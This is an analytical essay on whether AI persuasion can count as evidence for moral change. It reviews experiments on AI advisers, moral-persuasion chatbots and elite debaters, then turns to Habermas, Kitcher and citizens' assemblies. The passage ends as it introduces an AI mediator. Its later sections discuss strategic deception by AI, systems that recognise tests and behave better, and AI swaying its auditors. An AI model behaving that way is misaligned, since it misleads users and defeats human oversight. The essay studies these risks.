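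With feedback, people became much more wary of a bad adviser. Without it, an adviser that had been wrong every time still talked 48% of them out of a right answer they had been almost certain of. The difference between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that these students could tell a good adviser from a bad one. In an earlier experiment that used the questions people were least sure about, advisers persuaded about 90% of people who got no feedback, whatever the adviser's record. Liu and colleagues found a little more learning, with people becoming slightly less willing over the ten questions to follow Claude when it was wrong, but no less willing when it was right.

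### When does the truth have an advantage?

Jones and colleagues also combined conversations from all their experiments in which an adviser's record could not have affected the result. They estimate that an AI adviser's truth advantage was only about one percentage point with people who were 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 points with people who were 90% confident. More confident people were much harder to persuade when they were right, but only a little harder when they were wrong.

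This may be because people who are confident and right often know something that shows why the false argument is wrong, while people who are guessing have nothing to check it against. But confidence alone is a poor sign that someone is right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were deliberately hard, so this figure would probably be lower for everyday matters. People who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, but those who like effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

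Some false claims were hard even for an AI to defend. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days would reach half its final size. The answer is day nine. When the model had to argue for day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, AI advisers conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. The truth had an advantage here because it was easy to demonstrate once someone did the sum.

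The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The humans succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. Being persuaded was therefore evidence that the adviser was arguing for the truth, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 for humans and about 1.2 for GPT-5. The experiment was too small to establish that the truth advantages of humans and GPT-5 differ.

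The human advisers succeeded in defending false answers only 26% of the time when they had rejected those answers in the initial quiz, compared with 43% when they had chosen them. People may find it awkward to lie, or difficult to make a good case for something they don't believe. If so, part of the advantage that truth has in ordinary argument comes from speakers' own beliefs and scruples, and that part might disappear when a chatbot does the arguing.

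The AI results also leave open whether models argued better for true answers because those answers were true or because the models would have given them anyway. If the second explanation is right, a model might have the same advantage when arguing for a mistake it learned in training. On moral questions, this could make a developer's opinions easier to spread than opposing ones, and an observer might wrongly conclude that those opinions spread more easily because they were true.

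### Chatbots with opposite moral principles

Psychologists have begun to run similar experiments on moral judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One followed deontological principles, which say that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. The other followed utilitarian principles, which say that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

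The researchers measured people's principles using ten dilemmas in which a harmful act would do a lot of good, and ten in which a similar act would do much less good. Someone who often accepts harm in the first set but rejects it in the second is paying attention to consequences. Suppose a woman rejects the harmful act in four of the first ten dilemmas and nine of the second ten. Her utilitarian score is the difference between these rates, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Her deontological score is 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which estimates how often she rejects harm when she isn't deciding by consequences. The two scores can change separately, so a person can become more utilitarian without becoming less deontological.

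In the first study, 124 people judged all twenty dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and the utilitarian chatbot raised their utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again, and much of the difference between the two groups remained. The average person who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot still had a higher utilitarian score than roughly three quarters of those who had talked to the deontological one.

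That study had no group without a chatbot, but a second study of 274 Americans included people who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with them, those who talked to the deontological chatbot became more deontological and less utilitarian. Those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot became more utilitarian, but their deontological scores did not change significantly.

People discussed the same twenty dilemmas that the researchers used to measure their principles, so some may have remembered particular verdicts without changing how they thought about ethics. To look for wider effects, Lyu and colleagues also asked about eleven policies outside the chatbots' assigned topics. They estimate that the deontological chatbot, by raising people's deontological scores, made them less willing to vote for each of the eleven, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and restrictions on guns.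 The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. These estimates assume that the scores influenced people's views on the policies. The experiment could not establish this, because something else about the conversations might have affected both.

### Pushing people towards the middle

In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, a chatbot pushed moral ratings towards the middle of the scale. This result is harder to interpret, because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, an effect called regression to the mean.

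To check for this, the researchers compared the cases in which the chatbot tried to change people's minds with control cases whose ratings had started on the same side of the scale. Ratings of the control cases did not change significantly straight after the conversations, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the immediate shifts. Two weeks later, however, ratings of the control cases that had started out harsh were significantly milder, although nobody had argued for leniency. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same over those two weeks.

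Teng and colleagues conclude that regression to the mean does not explain the chatbot's lasting effects, but their check supports this less well than it supports the immediate effects. If the control ratings fell while the others did not change, the gap between them narrowed, and some of the people whom the chatbot had made more lenient might have become so anyway. A better test would compare the full change from the first rating to the last in both sets of cases. The effects on punishment were weaker still. By the follow-up, people's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers had moved no further in the chatbot's direction than they had in the control cases.

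Another reason for caution is that the researchers had chosen cases that an earlier group rated, on average, slightly below the middle of the scale. One was about a judge who takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. When the chatbot pushed people towards the middle, it was therefore mostly pushing them towards the typical opinion. To make people more lenient, it drew attention to things like a wrongdoer's motives and the pressures they were under. To make them stricter, it emphasised foreseeable harm and the duties of someone's role. A sensible friend might do much the same for anyone who seemed to be overreacting or underreacting. If moderate judgements were correct in these cases, the chatbot moved people towards the truth from both sides.

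The researchers would have had to randomize the direction of persuasion to find out whether the AI could move people away from the truth just as easily. Lyu and colleagues did assign their two chatbots at random, so their study is better evidence about whether moral persuasion works equally well for opposing views.

### Movement in both directions and the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio isn't necessarily 1 just because chatbots can move people in either direction. Suppose that one chatbot persuades 50% of people that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, and another persuades 20% that it is right. The first view has spread two and a half times as easily as the second, but an observer who doesn't know which view is correct can't tell whether argument has favoured the true view or the false one.

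If both chatbots instead persuade 40% of people, the wrong view spreads as easily as the correct one, whichever that is. If this happened across many moral questions, an observer could conclude that the ratio for this sort of persuasion was about 1 without first settling any of the questions. The first study by Lyu and colleagues comes fairly close to this, because each chatbot raised the score it was meant to raise by a similar amount, relative to how much people's changes varied. The participants' new principles are therefore strong evidence of which chatbot they talked to, but very weak evidence about ethics.

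This reasoning works only when the two sides are about equally persuasive. If one is much more persuasive, researchers need an independent way to tell which side is right. In the quiz experiments they could look up the answers, but there are no agreed answers to look up in ethics.

The same lack makes it hard for people to learn which moral advisers to trust. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback on advice often comes late, can be explained in several ways, or never comes, as with many political and personal questions. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to tell his dying father a comforting lie. He may see that the lie worked and his father died peacefully, but he can't learn from this whether his father had a right to the truth. He can judge that only by his own moral views, which the chatbot may also have changed.

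People do get some feedback on the factual parts of moral questions. If an adviser says that hens don't mind living in cages, a researcher can test whether the hens will work to get out. People can also notice when a principle leads to a conclusion they can't accept, or when those affected by it object. These checks are slower and easier to dispute than being told the answer to a quiz question after five minutes. A corrective conversation about ethics would have a similar problem, because someone would have to decide who needed correcting. A government that was sure farming animals is acceptable could use such conversations to "correct" everyone who had come to doubt it, and might do so very effectively.

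We can't use people's confidence to tell which moral views are right either. In the quiz experiments, people who were confidently right resisted false arguments, which is why persuaders moved people more easily towards the truth. If most people in a society are confidently wrong about a moral question, they will resist arguments for the right view instead. Many slaveholders were certain that slavery was justified, and they resisted very good arguments against it.

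### Some moral views may still be hard to defend

None of these experiments shows that every moral view is equally easy to argue for. Lyu and colleagues chose two traditions that philosophers have defended for centuries, and thoughtful people disagree about the dilemmas that divide the two. This is like testing for a truth advantage using only the quiz questions people are least sure about, where Jones and colleagues found almost no advantage. A chatbot told to argue that torturing cats is fine might do as badly as the one that had to defend day five for the sourdough.

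The conversations were also one-sided. Unlike the public in the open argument about farming, participants talked to a single chatbot with nobody to contradict it. A bad moral argument that persuades people in a short conversation might fail once someone argues against it.

Requiring accuracy could also help when a moral dispute depends on facts. A persuader who had to tell the truth would have struggled to defend the slaveholders' claim that slaves were content. But a deontologist and a utilitarian can agree on every fact about a dilemma and still disagree about what to do. A chatbot could argue for either side of such a dispute without saying anything false, so requiring accuracy would give neither side an advantage.

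Researchers could start looking for a moral truth advantage by having chatbots argue both sides of questions that almost everyone now considers settled, such as whether slavery is wrong. The accepted view would probably spread more easily. But people have heard that view defended all their lives and may never have heard a competent case against it, so the experiment might measure only familiarity. The same test in 1700 might have found an equally large advantage for the opposite view.

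## Would a superhuman persuader erase the distinction?

In the quiz experiments, people who heard a skilled persuader and stayed unconvinced gave the best evidence about which answer was right. A superhuman persuader, a system that changes minds more effectively than the best humans, might leave almost no one unconvinced. Some people who worry about advanced AI go further and argue that rational persuasion and manipulation no longer differ if the speaker is good enough.

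### How AI compares with the best human persuaders

In short text conversations, AI is already more persuasive than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policy issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group who chatted about something non-political. The AI systems shifted them 4.6 points further.

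Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They used a tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but they improved by only about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The coached debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, whereas the AI had written 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of roughly human length at human speed, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

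The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying information faster than people can, not from a secret technique. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. A trick of phrasing should also have remained partly effective in short messages. This evidence is indirect, because the restriction changed length and speed together, and some techniques might need more than fifty words to work.

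The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Changing someone's mind about a policy in fifteen minutes is also only a small part of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, includes building relationships, starting movements and shaping what people pay attention to. Linch guesses that, by this broader standard, current systems fall between the median human and the median professional.

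### When a speaker can foresee the effect of every wording

Suppose Mara asks a very capable system whether she should stop eating pork. It predicts that she will keep eating pork if it answers in a plain paragraph, stop if it presents the same facts on slides, and ask her butcher, who will reassure her, if it says nothing. Whatever it does, it seems to decide what she eats. According to the argument from prediction, such a system therefore can't simply inform her.

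One reply is that nobody could predict people so well. In a chaotic system, tiny unknown differences grow until forecasts fail, and human lives may be chaotic. A reader of the online essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* answered that a good pinball player doesn't need to predict every bounce, only to keep the ball where the flippers can reach it. A persuader could likewise adjust as the conversation went on. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* replies instead that a better simulation of Mara doesn't make her decisions for her. If the system showed her a proof that she would give up pork, she could defy it by ordering a ham sandwich. This may preserve her free will, but most persuaders won't show her their predictions, and a decision can be entirely her own without giving an observer any evidence about whether eating pork is wrong.

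A better answer is that foreseeing an effect differs from selecting for it. A doctor may know that a diagnosis will make a patient cry, yet not choose her words to cause tears. Suppose that an accurate summary of the evidence on pigs would convince 70 out of 100 listeners if eating pork is wrong, and 30 if it isn't. A system with perfect foresight could name in advance who will be convinced, but if it gives the summary, the likelihood ratio is still 70/30, or about 2.3. If, with the same foresight, it instead picks whatever wording will convince 95 listeners whether or not eating pork is wrong, the ratio is 1.

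A defender of the argument can reply that "give an accurate summary" doesn't settle which accurate summary to give. Gorin's doctor could truthfully say either that 90% of patients survive or that 10% die. Suppose the system can choose between a blunt wording and a gentle one, both equally accurate. If eating pork is wrong, the blunt one convinces 80 listeners and the gentle one 60. If it isn't, they convince 40 and 20. Always picking the blunt wording then lowers the ratio between the two cases only from 3 to 2. But if one wording would convince 95 people and the other 5, whether or not eating pork is wrong, the result depends only on the wording. The system could toss a coin to avoid steering Mara, but then her conclusion would reflect only how the coin landed. So the argument has some force where people are very sensitive to wording, as they may be when the order of the arguments decides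 what they conclude. But such people would be just as affected by the wording of a speaker who couldn't foresee their reactions.

Selection can also happen long before the conversation. Developers might reward a system for every listener it wins over, until it habitually chooses persuasive words without predicting anything about Mara. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) calls this "metastrategic" persuasion and gives the example of a model whose biased values lead it to present facts selectively. This can happen without anyone intending a particular deception. *Manipulative Machines*, a chapter in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, tentatively favours changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do. The process test doesn't need a new concept, because it depends only on what the training selected for.

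### Finding a convincing case for anything

The argument from search is more worrying. A strong enough system could generate thousands of arguments for a conclusion, test them on a simulated listener, and present the most convincing one. If it can find a convincing case for any view, then being convinced by it is no evidence that the view is correct.

Suppose each new argument has a 2% chance of convincing a given audience if the view is right, and a 0.5% chance if it is wrong. The system keeps trying until an argument works or it runs out of attempts.

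| Arguments the system can try | Finds a convincing one if the view is right | Finds a convincing one if the view is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% | about 1.0 |

Right views remain four times as easy to argue for, but after a thousand attempts, the fact that an argument persuades its audience is almost no evidence that the view is right. An audience that would judge a randomly chosen argument well may judge very poorly when it hears only the most persuasive of a thousand.

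However, the table is based on the assumption that a long enough search will find a convincing argument for any wrong view, which isn't always true. A program that accepts only valid proofs will never accept that 91 is prime, however many attempts a system makes, because 91 is 7 times 13. Suppose a certain audience could be convinced of 90% of right moral views but only 30% of wrong ones. A system that searches forever will still convince it of only those views, so the ratio never falls below 3. Search erases the evidence only if equally convincing cases exist for wrong views.

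Nobody knows how often a persuader could make a convincing case for a false moral view, because researchers have no agreed answers in ethics to test persuaders against. Moral arguments usually rest on a premise that the listener finds plausible, and no program can check such premises. Slaveholders found convincing arguments for slavery without the help of computers. The safest guess may be that the answer varies a lot by topic, and that a persuader could argue for either side of a dispute about what we owe future generations much more easily than it could defend torturing cats.

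Akbulut and colleagues treat the listener's scrutiny as the hurdle for rational persuaders. Scrutiny separates right views from wrong ones only where the wrong ones would fail it, and a long search for convincing arguments makes that failure less likely. A persuader can also search during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims works, including that it raises the chance of hitting on the argument a particular person finds most convincing.

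An observer who knew how many attempts the search took could recover some of the lost evidence. On the figures in the table, an argument that convinces the audience at the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the first success comes at about the ninety-second attempt, the ratio is 1, because the earlier failures cancel out the success. If it comes at the two-hundredth, the ratio is about one fifth, so the audience's conversion should lower the observer's confidence in the view. In all three cases the listeners hear a single excellent argument and don't know how many drafts failed before it.

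### The same speech from two systems

The argument from indistinguishability is that listeners cannot tell an honest argument from one a system selected to win. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. But someone who hears 37 claims in 15 minutes has less than half a minute to inspect each one, including the time spent replying. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

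If people already miss plain errors, they will hardly notice a skilful selection of truths. The selection could still be manipulative, just as a banknote forged well enough to fool every shopkeeper is still counterfeit because of where it came from.

Suppose two systems give Mara the same speech against pork, word for word. One, the inquirer, studied the evidence first and would have defended pork if the evidence had pointed the other way. The other, the advocate, has a contract with a plant-based sausage company and would have opposed pork whatever the evidence. The inquirer argues against pork 80% of the time if eating it is wrong and 20% of the time if it isn't, while the advocate always argues against it. Mara starts out undecided and knows nothing about pigs beyond what she hears.

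| What Mara knows about the speaker | Likelihood ratio of the speech | Her confidence that eating pork is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is the inquirer | 4 | 80% |
| It is the advocate | 1 | 50% |
| It could equally well be either | 1.5 | 60% |

Mara hears the same words in all three rows, so she can't tell from the speech which row she is in. In the bottom row, she can use only part of the evidence that the inquirer would have given her. She should also raise her estimate that the speaker is the advocate from a half to two thirds, because the advocate was always going to give this speech and the inquirer might not have.

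If Mara knew all the evidence and could check every step, the difference between the systems wouldn't matter, because she could judge the argument for herself. But a persuader far ahead of its audience will often use evidence the audience can't check. The difference matters most in these cases, where the persuader is also hardest to judge.

If a listener can't tell rational persuasion from manipulation, the listener can't apply the test, but the difference remains and someone else may still be able to detect it. Researchers can rerun software under different conditions, which they can't do with a preacher. They could give a hundred copies of a system a file of studies in which pigs in crates show signs of distress, and give another hundred copies the same file with the results reversed. The inquirer should change sides when the results are reversed. They could also keep the file the same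 and change the client from a sausage company to a pig farmers' union, in which case the inquirer should not change sides. Jones and Bergen define strategic deception similarly, as the behaviour of a system that can produce true statements but misleads people selectively when its instructions or rewards favour doing so. Researchers can detect this by varying the rewards, but not from a single transcript.

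Such tests have two weaknesses. First, a capable system might recognise the doctored file as a test and behave better than usual. Second, even if it behaved naturally, the tests couldn't show whether its moral principles were true. Researchers can reverse a finding about distress, but they can't reverse the moral claim that distress in pigs matters. A system whose developers had given it a mistaken moral principle would respond correctly to every change in the facts and still argue for wrong conclusions. Changing the client can show only that the system's principles don't depend on who it works for.

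An honest persuader can also make public opinion useless as additional evidence. Suppose the inquirer talks to a whole country and convinces almost everybody, whichever side it takes. The converts are then like the followers of Goldman's guru, and even fifty million of them add almost no evidence beyond the inquirer's own opinion. People would do better to listen to the inquirer than to the advocate, but the public's agreement would no longer be a check on the inquirer's judgement.

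### Could anyone be that persuasive?

Many people doubt that such a persuader is possible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the blog AI Snake Oil, predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The debating results don't refute this prediction, since people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI raised about 15 pence more per person for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but that doesn't refute it either, because the most anyone could lose was a £1 bonus.

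Skill at persuasion may also have a low ceiling, as it does in noughts and crosses, where a genius can't beat a sensible ten-year-old who knows the game. Humans have been persuading and resisting each other for as long as they have had language, so the best persuaders may already be near the limit of what words can do. The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters fits this idea. But the researchers had only instructed general-purpose models to persuade, and Jones and Bergen point out that developers could reward models directly for changing minds. This kind of training has produced programs that play the board game Go better than their makers, and it might produce arguments that work for reasons nobody understands.

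*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something that isn't in the child's interest, and adds that people's defences against each other's tricks may not work against a machine's. The comparison shows that large gaps in persuasive ability exist, but it's less clear that it shows how one adult could be so much more persuasive than another. Adults also sometimes fail to persuade young children, so the more intelligent party doesn't always succeed.

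People can also refuse to listen. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterms used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, so this error can't rule out a small effect from the ads, but it is evidence against a large one.

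Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provides stronger evidence from an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing its aim. This shifted their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The secret chatbot had far fewer chances to make its case, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy weakens persuasion, but it does suggest that the hidden operator in the farming example would change people's views only slowly.

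We can combine Kalla's figures with the earlier ones for open argument. Suppose a citizen who has heard only open argument accepts the new view of farming with probability 0.6 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, a ratio of 3, and that a persuader adds the same amount to both probabilities. Adding one percentage point lowers the ratio to 0.61/0.21, or about 2.9. Adding 21 points lowers it to 0.81/0.41, or about 2. So the sceptics are right that a persuader nobody talks to does little harm to the evidence, but ordinary conversation can weaken it substantially, without hypnosis, if enough people agree to take part.

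Linch likewise denies that superhuman persuasion must involve hypnosis or impossibly good arguments, and suggests imagining a system much better than Bill Clinton at politics. Such a system might not need to interrupt anyone, because people would come to it for advice.

Finally, rival persuaders might cancel each other out. If the sausage company and the pig farmers' union both hire superhuman advocates, neither can simply get its way. But Mara might then keep roughly the views she started with, even if they were wrong. The two sides also have to be evenly matched, as with the columnist and the farmers' union, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying the models could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Whether a debate between capable systems would do more than leave Mara's views unchanged depends on whether false claims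 are easier to attack than true ones.

### Which criteria survive

A superhuman persuader would most weaken the test of endorsement on reflection. A system that can foresee what Mara will think today can perhaps foresee what she will think in a month, after she has learned how it convinced her. It could then choose, from the arguments that would convince her, one that she will go on endorsing. Linch worries that AI persuasion could entrench preferences that a better process of reflection wouldn't have produced. Mara's endorsement alone would show very little. It would still be some evidence if the system had never selected for it, or if similar people who had never talked to the system came to the same view.

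The ban on exploiting biases still holds in principle, but a checklist of known tactics is no longer much use for enforcing it. A persuader with a thousand good arguments to choose from doesn't need false urgency or appeals to fear, and any new weakness it found in human reasoning wouldn't be on the list. Researchers can still test the system without identifying the weakness, by having it argue both sides of questions with known answers. The results may not carry over to moral questions, but if the system can convince people of false answers in physics as easily as true ones, there is little reason to hope that they would judge its moral arguments any better.

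Reliance on reasons can still distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, but only on its strictest reading. Almost anything a superhuman persuader brings about will involve considerations that the listener takes to be reasons, and most of them may be good ones. The distinction therefore depends on whether she heard a fair sample of the relevant reasons, and she can't judge that from the sample. An observer would have to know what the system left out and how it chose the rest, including how many arguments it tried and discarded.

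Transparency becomes the most important of the four, but a label reading "AI-generated" isn't nearly enough. People need to know who picked the conclusion, what the training rewarded, and what the system would have argued if the evidence or the client had been different. Someone other than the persuader has to choose which of these facts to reveal, because a company that discloses whatever makes people trust its system is using the disclosure to persuade them. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) argues that revealing the factors behind an algorithm's output can be manipulative, and that his account of manipulation as indifference explains why.

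Someone else therefore has to examine the system, with access to its training records and permission to rerun it on altered evidence. That person may need protection from it too. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit them. An auditor who asks a superhuman persuader whether it is honest, and finds the answer convincing, has learned about as much as Mara did. Counting how often the system changes sides when the studies are reversed is safer, because the result doesn't depend on the auditor being convinced by anything the system says.

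## Can fair public procedures do what checks on individuals cannot?

To check one person's change of mind, an investigator would have to find out what she heard, what the persuader left out and what she would otherwise have concluded. Nobody can do this for fifty million people. Courts have a similar problem with juries, and they mostly solve it by controlling what happens before the verdict rather than asking jurors how they reached it. They make sure that both sides speak, that each can question the other's witnesses, and that nobody has bribed the jury. A society could likewise judge a moral change by the conditions under which people discussed it.

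A procedure can also be repeated, unlike a whole country's change of mind. Suppose an assembly of randomly chosen citizens hears both sides and adopts the new view of farming, and the likelihood ratio for this result is 3, as it was for open argument. If three assemblies that never communicate all adopt the view, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which would raise an undecided observer's confidence to 96%. But this assumes that the assemblies' mistakes are independent. If the same slanted briefing book decided all three votes, the second and third would add no evidence, just as extra followers of Goldman's guru add none. Assemblies from one country may also share prejudices that their members held before any briefing.

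### Habermas's rules and Kitcher's conversations

The best-known account of fair discussion comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). Kant thought that a person could test a moral rule alone, by asking whether everyone could will it. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, replies that people have to do this together, because nobody can reliably imagine how a rule looks to everyone else. Under his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a discussion where they exchange reasons. That includes accepting, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if everybody followed the norm.

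Habermas thinks that anyone who argues seriously must presuppose four things about the discussion: it excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal chance to speak, people mean what they say, and only the better reasons move anyone to agree. The shame campaign breaks the last rule, and an advocate working for a sausage company breaks the rule about sincerity. The rule about inclusion covers something the four process criteria leave out, because Mara could reason impeccably about pork without ever hearing from a slaughterhouse worker.

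The pigs can't take part in the discussion either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* says that participants may speak for absent people, including those not yet born, by imagining their point of view. It adds that this nearly removes the difference between a real discussion and one person thinking alone, since two people could end up imagining everybody else. In a debate about farming, the result would depend heavily on who chose the person speaking for the pigs.

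Philip Kitcher, who regards morality as a social tool, also ties progress to conversation. In the ideal conversation of his "democratic contractualism", everyone whom the outcome could affect takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others with sympathy and as equals. The conversation begins when somebody complains about a situation. If the participants agree that the complaint is urgent, they look for a response they could all endorse. A change counts as progress if it would survive an endless series of such conversations.

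*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) asks whether a good procedure only makes progress likely or is what makes a change count as progress. In a criminal trial, the defendant did or didn't commit the crime whatever the jury decides, whereas in a fair lottery the draw itself makes someone the rightful winner. The process test needs moral discussion to resemble a trial, because if it resembles a lottery, agreement isn't evidence of any further fact. *Prospects* interprets Kitcher as holding the lottery view. Habermas partly agrees with that view, since he thinks agreement helps to make a norm valid but is only evidence that a factual claim is true.

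The lottery view has trouble with people who have learned to accept their situation. Kitcher's example is women who were brought up to believe that certain ambitions were not for them, and who therefore never complained. He wants societies to review such restrictions from time to time even if nobody objects. *Prospects* answers that, if nothing outside the procedure counts, it is hard to explain why anyone ought to look for problems nobody has raised. The same difficulty applies to hens, which will never be able to raise a problem themselves.

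### Can people approach the ideal by degrees?

No actual debate has met these conditions. Kellogg (2022), in a review of Kitcher's *Moral Progress*, reports a commentator's objection that much moral progress has come from oppressed people seizing power, not from conversation. The American suffragists, for example, were not invited to converse. When officials in St. Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, she took her case to the Supreme Court, and its nine justices, all men, ruled against her. Kitcher regards such exclusion as a correctable error and thinks past progress would have been faster and more thorough if people had used his method. Kellogg doubts that conversation alone can change entrenched habits. He thinks it took the prosecution and imprisonment of Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients die, to make Americans reconsider assisted death.

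Kitcher intends his method for real people, who can follow it imperfectly. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he calls the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, set up by President Macron, a good start. But meeting one of his conditions more fully may mean meeting another less fully. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, points to a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. An inclusive conversation has to include a rancher who despises vegetarians, but his presence may make it less sympathetic.

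*Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (Estlund, 2006) raises a more general difficulty, which economists call the problem of the second best. When people break one rule of an ideal, keeping the other rules may make things worse. For example, the duty not to interrupt may lapse in a meeting where everyone else is interrupting. Suppose meat companies buy nearly all the advertising, while their critics give calm talks to empty halls. A noisy protest outside a supermarket would depart further from ideal discussion, but it might get the critics' reasons heard.

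Estlund thinks that even a disruptive tactic should serve the purposes that the broken rule was meant to serve. This requirement would help to distinguish a protest that brings out a neglected argument from a shame campaign that makes people afraid to answer. Estlund also thinks that formal meetings should follow the ideal rules as closely as possible. If so, a citizens' assembly is a better place to approximate Habermas's conditions than a whole society, where rules against emotional persuasion would forbid most good films.

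### What happens when citizens deliberate

In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of people, let them discuss the issues, and survey them again. Bzdek (2026) describes America in One Room, which brought 523 people to Dallas in September 2019. They read balanced briefings vetted by experts from both parties, talked in small moderated groups, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed.

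Beforehand, Democrats and Republicans were extremely polarised on 26 of the 49 proposals. After the weekend, they had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and significantly closer on 19. Some changes were very large. Fishkin and his colleague Larry Diamond reported that Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to return fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* compares the participants with a control group who answered the same questions without attending, so events in the news are unlikely to have caused the changes.

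PolicyEd, an educational website, reports that a year later the participants had largely gone back to their old policy views and their old feelings about the other party. But those who had previously taken little interest in politics were still more engaged than similar people in the control group, and Bradburn and colleagues found differences in how people voted. The reversal is hard to interpret. Perhaps the participants had reached better views in Dallas and lost them after hearing partisan news for a year, or perhaps they had gone along with pleasant strangers for a weekend.

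Convergence is also weak evidence that people are getting closer to the truth. If one party starts at 3 on a ten-point scale, the other starts at 9, and both move to 6, the disagreement disappears. But if the right answer is 9, one party has improved and the other has got worse. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) therefore separates three kinds of change: whether people moved relative to one another, whether the group's opinions became more or less spread out, and whether extreme views softened. Regression to the mean can look like softening, so a control group is important here too. More encouragingly, the study's analysis of discussion transcripts suggests that people were more likely to take up arguments that were well reasoned.

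*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compares 22 mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who deliberate on behalf of the wider public. Participants reasoned better where the organisers combined early group-building activities with long periods of deliberation. Asking participants how much their opinions have changed is of limited use, because in two mini-publics with 135 and 207 members, people were generally unaware of having revised their opinions unless the change was drastic.

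Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is the most famous case involving a moral question. In 2017, after five weekends on abortion, 64% of the members who voted wanted it to be legal for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. Many politicians thought this was far more liberal than public opinion, but in a referendum a year later, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly's vote anticipated the public's, but that doesn't show that either was right. Opponents of abortion could say that both had heard the same mistaken arguments.

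### An AI that looks for common ground

Human facilitators are expensive, and an assembly can include only a tiny part of the public. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine.

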